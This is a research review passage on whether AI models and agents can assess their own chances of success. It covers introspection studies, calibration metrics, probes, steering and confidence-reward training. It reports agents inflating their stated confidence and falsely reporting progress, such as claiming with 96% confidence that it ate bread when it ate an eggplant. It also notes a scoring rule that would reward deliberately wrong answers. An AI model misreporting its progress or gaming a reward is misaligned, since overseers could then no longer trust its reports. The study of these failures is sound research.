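In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour can do so more accurately than another model trained to predict that behaviour. They asked questions such as what the second character of a model's response to a given prompt would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with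 31.8%. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, so the advantage didn't come from one model being stronger.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This resembles changing an agent's competence to see whether its estimates change too. They suggest that the model makes these predictions by internally simulating its response and then extracting the property it was asked about.

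Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour disappeared on harder questions. They couldn't predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would abandon an answer when challenged, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that a model may predict itself best because it is more similar to itself than to any other model, just as it may predict a close relative well because the two are similar. They tested 21 open models without extra training, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They compared each model's answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" with the probabilities that it and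 other models gave the sentences. After controlling for similarity, they found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities. Binder and colleagues' trained models might still have had such access, but that study didn't control for similarity in this way.

Later results are also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other families of models did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that when two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

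*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the earlier findings. A model may predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can because it uses the same learned concepts to predict as it does to act. This advantage doesn't require the model to monitor its own processing.

### Privileged access to one's own success

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have privileged access to whether their own answers will be right. For each of three models, they trained probes to predict its success from either its own activity as it read the question or another model's. Across all questions, another model's activity usually worked about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, and this overlap could have hidden any private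 information.

They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity then had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but no advantage on mathematics.

This comparison puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Suppose Llama recognises an obscure name and Qwen doesn't. A probe on Llama's activity will tend to predict that Qwen will succeed, because the two usually succeed together, but on these questions that prediction is always wrong. The 5% may therefore overstate how much extra information Qwen's own activity contains. The outsider's disadvantage also makes the lack of an advantage for Qwen's own activity on mathematics more striking.

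In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. When asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, they did about as well, at 0.28.

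The evaluation closest to a success estimate measured the models' ability across academic subjects. The table shows how accurately each source predicted where a model would do well.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's results |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.43 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.62 |
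| Average of other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a single model, so there was little private information to find. The models' predictions also missed much of what could have been inferred from other models' results. Asking about "you" did raise the scores that models predicted.

The newest models were not clearly better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.36 for the newest models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The newest models also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

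Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their results differ from those of Binder and colleagues. A model computes its next word on the spot, so training can teach it to report a property of that word. But it never computes how often it would behave a certain way across many situations, so it has no such frequency to report. The outcome of the login repair is more like the second case, because it depends on dozens of steps the agent hasn't yet taken.

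## How should self-assessment in AI agents be tested?

A coding agent's success in repairing a login depends on dozens of steps, so a test of its self-assessment has to track it throughout the attempt. Critics of the animal experiments have found many ways in which sensible choices can be mistaken for self-knowledge. Most of their objections also apply to AI agents and lead to the following requirements.

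| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Control for surface cues | Mistaking a reaction to a task's length, topic or format for an estimate of success |
| Compare the agent with an outside predictor | Crediting the agent with self-knowledge when anyone with the same information could do as well |
| Compare attempts at the same task | Mistaking knowledge of which tasks are hard for knowledge of how this attempt is going |
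| Compare attempts at the same step | Mistaking the time an attempt has taken for a sign of how it will end |
| Offer an outside option and vary its payoff | Mistaking a fixed habit of stopping, or of never stopping, for good or bad self-assessment |
| Test transfer to new tasks without feedback | Mistaking learned payoffs for particular tasks for a general estimate |
| Intervene on the suspected signal | Mistaking information that is merely present for information the agent uses |

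Comparing attempts at the same step matters little for an animal whose trials last a few seconds, but it matters more for an agent because its attempts can vary greatly in length.

### Cues, payoffs and interventions

Hampton objected that an onlooker could often use the same cues as the animal. An onlooker can also partly predict whether a coding agent will succeed before the agent starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval, a published system for predicting agents' failures, and found that its AUROC across all tasks reached 0.72 before the agent had taken a step.

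But the outside predictor has to be good. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, estimated how hard tasks are for agents without running the agents. Their predictor ranked tasks reliably on the benchmarks used to build it, but extending it to new benchmarks remained an open problem. A researcher who relied on such a predictor in an unfamiliar setting might credit an agent with private knowledge just because the predictor was poor. To avoid this, researchers should train the predictor on the same kinds of task that the agent will face.

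An agent that uses surface cues may still be assessing itself. Subias and colleagues point out that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge. The controls should therefore measure how much accuracy remains after accounting for the cues, rather than disqualify every agent that uses them.

Varying the payoff for stopping addresses a problem in Ackerman's Delegate Game, where some models hardly ever delegated. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0 and stopping earns r. An agent that puts its chances at 0.6 should continue when r is 0.5 and stop when r is 0.7, so the payoff at which it switches roughly equals its estimate. If it continues even when r is 1, it is ignoring the payoffs, and we can't infer its estimate from its other choices. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* similarly argues for varying both the cost of checking and the value of the food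 in tests on monkeys, because a simple competition between responses can't easily explain a pattern that depends on both.

Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer a question only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it was already declining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Choices like these are better evidence of how an agent's estimates rank than of their exact values.

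The same researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B, and the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% at one extreme of steering to 7.0% at the other. They found the steering direction by comparing two sets of questions: those on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining, and those on which this preference was weaker. The direction may therefore encode a tendency to decline as well as confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts includes the model's confidence in the option to decline. Finding the direction when the model has no option to decline would give a cleaner test.

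To keep animals from learning during a test, researchers had to delay and scramble the results. With a language model, they can stop training and withhold the results, so the model can't learn from rewards during the test. It may still have learned something relevant beforehand.

### Why the usual score misleads

An agent that always predicts a 0.9 chance of success on the easier of the two Django tasks and a 0.1 chance on the harder one is perfectly calibrated. Its pooled AUROC, which compares successes and failures from all tasks, is 0.90, but its within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task, is 0.5.

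Suppose a second agent can't tell the two tasks apart but sometimes notices that an attempt is going wrong. It states a 0.3 chance of success in 70% of the attempts that fail and 30% of those that succeed, and 0.7 in all the others. It is also calibrated over the two tasks together.

| What the agent can judge | Brier score | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
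| Only the attempt | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agent that can judge only the task scores better on both the Brier score and the pooled AUROC, but only the agent that can judge the attempt would help an engineer decide whether to stop a repair halfway through.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues express the problem as an equation:

pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (cross-task AUROC)

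Here w is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task. For the two Django tasks, w is 0.18. In a collection with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, it was only 0.00068. If an estimate in that collection went from chance to perfect at ranking attempts at the same task, and its ranking of attempts at different tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.0003.

Research on people has the same problem. In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) imagine a visual test in which half the trials show nothing and half are obvious. People guess on the blank trials and get 50% right, and they get all the obvious ones right. Someone who felt confident on exactly the obvious trials would have an AUROC of 0.83 for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky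 one. In real data from 31 people, all five common measures of metacognitive ability were higher when the analysis mixed levels of difficulty than when it used a single level.

Within-task comparisons can go wrong too. Researchers often measure a task's difficulty for each attempt by the pass rate of the other attempts at that task. Bulut shows that this ranks every failure above every success at the same task. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each success gets 8/9, because one of the other nine attempts failed, while the failure gets 9/9. The calculation itself therefore makes the within-task AUROC 0. Measuring difficulty on a separate batch of attempts avoids this.

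An average over tasks can also hide a signal that exists in only a few of them. When Bulut examined 22 mathematics problems individually, three had clear early signs of failure, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those problems, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

Researchers also have to decide at what point in a task to take the estimate. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. The average AUROC of these estimates was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, but reached 0.85 at the last step. They suggest that the earlier estimates were worse because agents often change direction, as they did in 87% of attempts on one benchmark. Confidence in a search the agent later abandons is a poor guide to the outcome.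 The last-step result shows that the agents could recognise a good answer once they had it, not that they could predict whether they would find one.

Taking a monitor's reading halfway through an attempt is risky, because nobody knows where the middle is until the attempt ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor whose readings were taken at fractions of the finished attempt. Its AUROC was 0.630 a quarter of the way through, but only 0.566 at a fixed step that used about as much of the attempt. The attempt's final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the monitor's apparent advantage came from information it could not have had in real use.

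### Training an agent to predict its own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied several of these controls to agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. The agents did household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), played text adventure games (TextWorld) and shopped in a simulated online store (WebShop). After choosing each action, they wrote a number from 0 to 100 to show how confident they were that the whole attempt would succeed.

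Earlier training methods mostly rewarded confidence for matching whether the current answer or step was correct. Hathidara's main method instead used the final outcome of the attempt:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent's actual chance is p, its average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 0.3 chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 0.3, and only 0.43 by stating 0.9. The reward therefore pushes the stated figure towards the agent's value.

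High confidence might go with success because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because of where the agent is in the attempt. Hathidara separated these possibilities by calculating AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares steps from any successful attempt with steps from any failed one.
- Between-task AUROC gives every step its task's average confidence, so only differences between tasks count.
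- Within-task AUROC compares attempts at the same task.
- Depth-matched AUROC compares attempts at the same task and the same step, which leaves only foresight about the attempt.

A step's position in an attempt matters because successful attempts tend to end sooner. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 steps on one attempt and fails after 30 on another attempt at the same task. If its confidence depended only on the step number, dropping by one point at every step in both attempts, the within-task AUROC would still be 0.83.

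In the first experiments, the agents learned from recorded attempts. The table gives pooled AUROC on new recordings.

| Environment | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Step count and output length alone | Trained agent, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, step count and output length predicted success better than the trained agent did. The trained agent's confidence still contained information that those two measures did not, since the adjusted figures for the untrained agent were all close to 0.5. But each game had only one recorded attempt, so the extra information may have been about which games were hard.

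Hathidara then trained agents while they played ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task and four versions of the confidence reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. Training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. An agent that wrote a confidence of 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, so the worst of them did no better than an agent that always gave the same confidence.

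The AUROC figures show more clearly what the agents had learned. The first three rows of this table cover the first three steps of each attempt, and the last row covers all steps.

| Comparison | Untrained | Trained (range over four rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Depth-matched | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

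Most of the gain came from recognising hard tasks, and from recognising them sooner. Right after the first action, before the agent had seen any result, pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. None of the four versions met the criterion for within-task improvement that Hathidara had set in advance. That comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, but the margins of error make a gain of more than about 0.06 unlikely.

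The untrained agent had some foresight about its attempts, since its depth-matched figure of 0.633 was reliably above 0.5. Training did not reliably improve this foresight. One likely reason is that when all six attempts at a task end the same way, training raises or lowers the agent's confidence in the whole task without teaching it how one attempt differs from another.

The TextWorld results were slightly more encouraging. On tasks that allowed a direct comparison, within-task AUROC rose by 0.070 when measured over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when measured over the full attempt. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format did about as well on the early measure, so Hathidara does not credit the gain to the confidence reward.

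Hathidara also didn't compare the agents with another model that had learned from the same outcomes. Such a model might have learned to recognise the hard tasks just as well.

### What AI agents make easier, and harder

Researchers can reset an AI agent to exactly the state it was in before a trial, which they can't do with an animal. They can also run many copies of the agent from any step and record all of its internal activity. This makes it easy to compare attempts at the same task and lets researchers directly measure the agent's value at a given step, meaning its chance of success from there. If 40 copies continue from the same half-finished repair and 24 succeed, the value is about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.08. Researchers can then compare the agent's estimate with 0.6 and not just with a single pass or fail.

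Bulut used copies to find out whether a model should continue or start again. The advantage of continuing is

(success rate from the partial solution) − (success rate of fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens)

In nine cases where a long partial solution usually led to success and the totals could be matched exactly, continuing beat restarting every time, by a median of 0.31. A test of self-assessment could let the agent choose between continuing and restarting, then compare its choice with the measured advantage.

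In small artificial tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible chance of success. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on tasks that required keeping track of something hidden. In one, a sequence of 0s and 1s grew one digit at a time, and the agent succeeded if the final number of 1s was even. At each step, the agent had a 50% chance of getting to choose the digit; otherwise it was random.

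The last digit decides the outcome. If the agent chooses it and has kept count, it succeeds. If the environment chooses it, the agent succeeds half the time. The best possible chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 until the last turn, whether the count so far is odd or even. A perfect player has to track the count, but its estimate of success never needs to change before then. A probe that found the count in its network would show that the agent tracks its situation, but not that it estimates its chance of success.

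Language models also pose a problem that animals don't, because they may have learned from descriptions of opt-out tests that a good subject declines the hard questions. A model may also have seen the solutions to a public benchmark, or lists of the tasks that agents usually fail. New, unpublished tasks reduce this risk but can't remove what the model has learned about such tests in general.

Payoffs are harder to interpret too. A monkey wants the food, but points affect a language model's choices only if its instructions or training make them matter. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Gemma 3 27B rarely declined when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the instructions that had worked for GPT-4o, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that affected it most. If they had stopped at the first wording, they might have concluded that the model couldn't use its confidence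 to decide when to decline.

### A complete test

Suppose a laboratory wants to test a coding agent whose network it can inspect. It writes several hundred repair tasks and keeps them private. In a pilot, the agent attempts each task ten times, and the laboratory selects 100 tasks on which the agent succeeded three to seven times. Tasks that are too easy would produce too few failures, since an agent that passes a task 98% of the time has only an 18% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. The pilot also provides a separate measure of difficulty.

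The agent then makes 20 new attempts at each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how much a within-task AUROC would vary by chance if the estimate were useless:

σ = √(Σ FS(F + S + 1)/12) / Σ FS

where F and S are the numbers of failures and successes at each task. With ten of each on all 100 tasks, σ is 0.013. An effect has to be about 2.8 times as large for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so these 2,000 attempts could reveal an AUROC of about 0.54. That would be far too weak to guide decisions about stopping. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts from one agent, stopping some of them early began to pay only at about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. But it would be enough to show that the estimate contains something about the attempt.

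At the start of each attempt and after steps 5, 10 and 20, the laboratory saves the agent's complete state and makes copies, while the original continues undisturbed:

- One copy states its chance of success.
- Other copies may stop for a payoff, which ranges from 0 to 1 and differs from copy to copy.
- In two attempts at each task, another 40 copies continue from step 10, and the share that succeed gives the agent's value at that point.

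Questioning a copy of the agent ensures that the question can't affect the original attempt. Comparisons between steps should use only attempts that reach step 20, because otherwise quick successes would count in the earlier figures but not the later ones.

The laboratory trains a probe on the agent's recorded activity at the saved points and tests it on tasks not used in training. For comparison, it trains one predictor on visible facts such as output length and error messages. It also trains a second, equally capable language model to predict the agent's success from the same record of its work, using the same outcomes and no more computation.

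The next step is to steer copies of the agent along the probe's direction, which was found without offering any option to stop. Suppose this lowers a copy's estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. The copy should then switch to stopping when the reward for stopping is 0.5, but still continue when it is 0.3 and still stop when it is 0.7. A copy that had only become more inclined to stop might stop even for no reward. The steered copies should also remain about as good at individual steps, and equally large pushes in random directions should have little effect.

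To test whether an agent's estimate of its chances of success is about that particular agent, the laboratory changes what the agent can do without telling it. The laboratory trains the agent to be worse at one kind of repair, such as fixing database queries, using examples that never mention ability or failure. It then asks for new estimates before the agent has attempted any repairs since this training. An outsider reading the same task descriptions would have no reason to expect the agent's performance to change.

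The last step is to repeat the measurements on a different kind of work, such as data analysis, without retraining the probe or showing the agent any results. If the probe and the steering still work, the signal is unlikely to be a collection of cues specific to code repair. The main results would bear on the four claims about representation as follows:

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
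| An outsider can read the estimate from the agent's internal activity | At the same step of the same task, the probe ranks successes above failures better than the visible facts do, and its readings rise and fall with the success rates of the 40 copies |
| The agent's behaviour depends on the estimate | Steering changes the payoff at which copies stop, but doesn't make them stop for nothing |
| The agent can report the estimate | The stated chance distinguishes attempts at the same task, and steering changes it even though the copies have the same record of work in front of them |
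| The estimate concerns this agent | After the hidden training, the estimate falls for database repairs but not for others, while the second model's prediction stays the same |

If the probe finds nothing, the laboratory can check whether the two attempts at a task differed in their chances of success. If the 40 copies succeed about equally often in both attempts, the outcome isn't yet decided at step 10, and even a perfect estimate would be the same for both. If their success rates clearly differ, the laboratory can train a copy of the whole network to predict success, much as Allchin trained networks directly on the hidden state to see whether they could represent it. If that copy learns to tell the attempts apart, the network could form the estimate, but the agent's ordinary training had not produced one that the probe could read.

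## How accurate are the chances of success that AI agents state?

Most studies so far use a simpler method than the complete test, asking an agent for its chance of success and comparing its answer with the outcome. This measures calibration well, but few of these studies compare repeated attempts at the same task, so their results mostly show whether agents can tell easy tasks from hard ones.

### Before and during the work

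In 2025, Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that failing at a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", and told the model to reply with only a percentage. In separate runs, the models tried to solve the tasks.

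Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, despite the warning. Most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the GPT and Llama models.

Another experiment tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 of the 500 software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of completing the repair after every call and again after submitting its work. The instructions stated that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not the success of the repair.

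All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call in four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning). Reasoning models did no better than the others.

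The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the repairs and later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but it also rose slowly on those that eventually failed. For example, a model's confidence might be 90% on the successes and 75% on the failures after ten calls, but 95% on nearly all repairs after fifty. Most of the difference would then be gone.

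Calibrated estimates should spread out during the work without rising on average. If a model succeeds at 60% of its repairs, its estimates should average 60% both at the start and near the end, when they may be close to 100% for six repairs in ten and close to 0% for the other four. When estimates rise for repairs that are going well, they have to fall for repairs that are going badly. The Sonnet models' estimates rose for the repairs that were going well but didn't fall for the others.

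A model of the same generation gave similar results on other tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five agent benchmarks tested, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

### What reviewers miss

In a February 2026 study, Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. As in the login example, separate agents built on the same model made the estimates. These agents could read the code but not run it.

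| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate from a reviewer | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate from a reviewer told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of a reviewer | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC of a reviewer told to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

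In all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the repairs slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers could see the finished patch. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences was statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that seeing the patch didn't clearly help.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts from what made the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the attempt, an agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the patch would depend on an exact name inside the browser engine that the agent couldn't look up. A reviewer then saw a patch whose logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but it failed.

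Telling reviewers to find bugs gave the best calibration for every model. For example, a one-line patch for a library catalogue failed, though an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would leave the new field out of its output, and had given the patch a 25% chance.

The same instruction can also lower estimates without making them more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 0.12 on patches that failed and by 0.11 on patches that worked. The other two models' estimates fell more on patches that failed than on those that worked (0.18 versus 0.05 for Gemini, and 0.16 versus 0.08 for Claude). That would mean these models had found real evidence when they looked for bugs, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

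### Why confidence rises

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents assess unfinished repairs, and the agents' confidence fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell about as much on repairs that succeeded as on repairs that failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which repairs would succeed.

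This is the opposite of what the Sonnet models did. One possible reason is that the Sonnet models were judging their own work in progress, while Kaddour's agents were reading someone else's, with a prompt that told them to look for signs of confusion. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether that explains the difference.

In Kaddour's figures, estimates do seem to depend on how the work looks. On the same 100 tasks, Claude's average estimate of success was 17% when it saw three quarters of the work and 61% when it saw a finished patch. A complete patch looks more like a solution than a partial one does, even when the partial repair is going well.

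A preference for their own work doesn't explain the agents' overconfidence. In a small comparison, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. All four averages were too high.

The most direct evidence on what raises confidence comes from *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on household tasks in simulated rooms. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, or undid something the model had achieved. At each step, the model judged whether its last action had made progress, forecast which parts of the task it would complete, and stated its confidence in that forecast.

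All eight models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. One agent was supposed to eat bread but ate an eggplant. It inferred that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 96% confidence.

From one step to the next, the models kept the same forecast 87.5% of the time, usually one of complete success. When the forecast didn't change, their confidence in it rose on average after they reported progress. It also rose after false reports of progress, but by less. An agent that counts useless steps as progress will therefore tend to grow more confident as it takes more of them. This could explain why the Sonnet models slowly grew more confident during repairs that were going to fail, although nobody has tested this explanation on those repairs.

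False progress could also distort the forecasts. When a model revised its forecast while reporting false progress, the share of the task it expected to finish rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, and its forecasts became less accurate. Over whole attempts, however, the models began by expecting almost complete success and gradually lowered the share they expected to finish, though it was still too high at the end. An agent in a room can often see that it has dropped the bread, but a coding agent may see nothing wrong with a patch that will fail a hidden test, and so have less reason to lower its estimate.

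### What models state and what can be read from them

A model's stated confidence often leaves out information that researchers can find elsewhere in the model, as the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues showed. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for example, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, but the probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72.

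Hathidara found the gap in the same model when it worked as an agent. Its uncertainty about its next words predicted success better than its stated confidence did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

In larger models, stated confidence can predict success as well as word probabilities do, or better. Li and colleagues tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on long research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence predicted success better than any measure based on word probabilities, for every model on every benchmark. Word probabilities may be a poor guide on these tasks because they partly reflect how predictable the wording is, and an agent can word a wrong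 answer as fluently as a right one.

Stated confidence can also matter for what a model does, since models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment accepted or refused work roughly in line with it. If stated confidence is too high, it is therefore useful to know where in the network the overestimate arises.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of overconfidence in two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confident and wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how this changed the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They concentrated on cases where this preference dropped sharply, meaning the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than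 in the correct one.

They then traced which parts of the network produced the difference. Most of it came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers, acting just before the model stated its number. These components were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

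When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activity of ten of these components in Llama with a fixed average, calibration error on a set of trivia questions fell from 0.570 to 0.018, and the Brier score improved from 0.495 to 0.161. However, a model that got a fifth of its answers right and stated 20% confidence every time would score about the same, with a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The result is good evidence about where in the model the inflation arises, but these scores don't show that the inflation was hiding a better-informed estimate.

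### Why a reward for correct answers doesn't teach doubt

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a chance p of being right earns an average reward of p, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does not favor stating "30%" over "95%". "I don't know" earns the same reward as an error, so any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average.

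Damani and colleagues add the same squared penalty that Hathidara later used for agents. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, their reward is

R = Y − (q − Y)²

and its average is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

As before, the model gets the highest average reward by stating p. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

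Some scoring rules that reward accurate confidence would encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose here. One example is a logarithmic penalty, the kind used when language models learn to predict text. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 0.3 chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the deliberately wrong answer also earns 0, but the honest one earns 0.09 on average.

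Damani and colleagues compared several methods on the questions that needed facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary how much a model could know.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
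| The same, with confidence from a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| The same, with confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 100% would get the scores in the top row. The Brier penalty corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. With the penalty, the model also learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which a general lowering of confidence couldn't have achieved. Some of that skill may be noticing that a paragraph is missing, which any reader could do.

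The benefit carried over to six sets of questions that the models hadn't trained on. The model trained with the penalty had an AUROC of 0.68 on them, compared with 0.50 for the model given ordinary training on correctness alone. Ordinary training also made the model's stated confidence worse on these questions, raising the calibration error from 0.40 in the original model to 0.46.

These were single answers, but an agent has to predict the outcome of a whole attempt. Hathidara's agents, trained with a similar reward, mainly learned which tasks were hard.

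### What rescaling can correct

Developers can also correct stated confidence without retraining the model. They collect past estimates and outcomes, then fit two numbers, a and b, in

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A negative b lowers every estimate, and an a between 0 and 1 pulls the estimates closer together. As long as a is above 0, their order stays the same, and so does AUROC.

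This kind of rescaling cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas asking the reviewers to find bugs had only reduced it to 0.30. But the rescaled reviews still had an AUROC of 0.58. When calibrated estimates rank patches this poorly, most of them must be close to the overall success rate, which was 35%. An engineer would learn from them that about a third of the patches work, but little about which ones.

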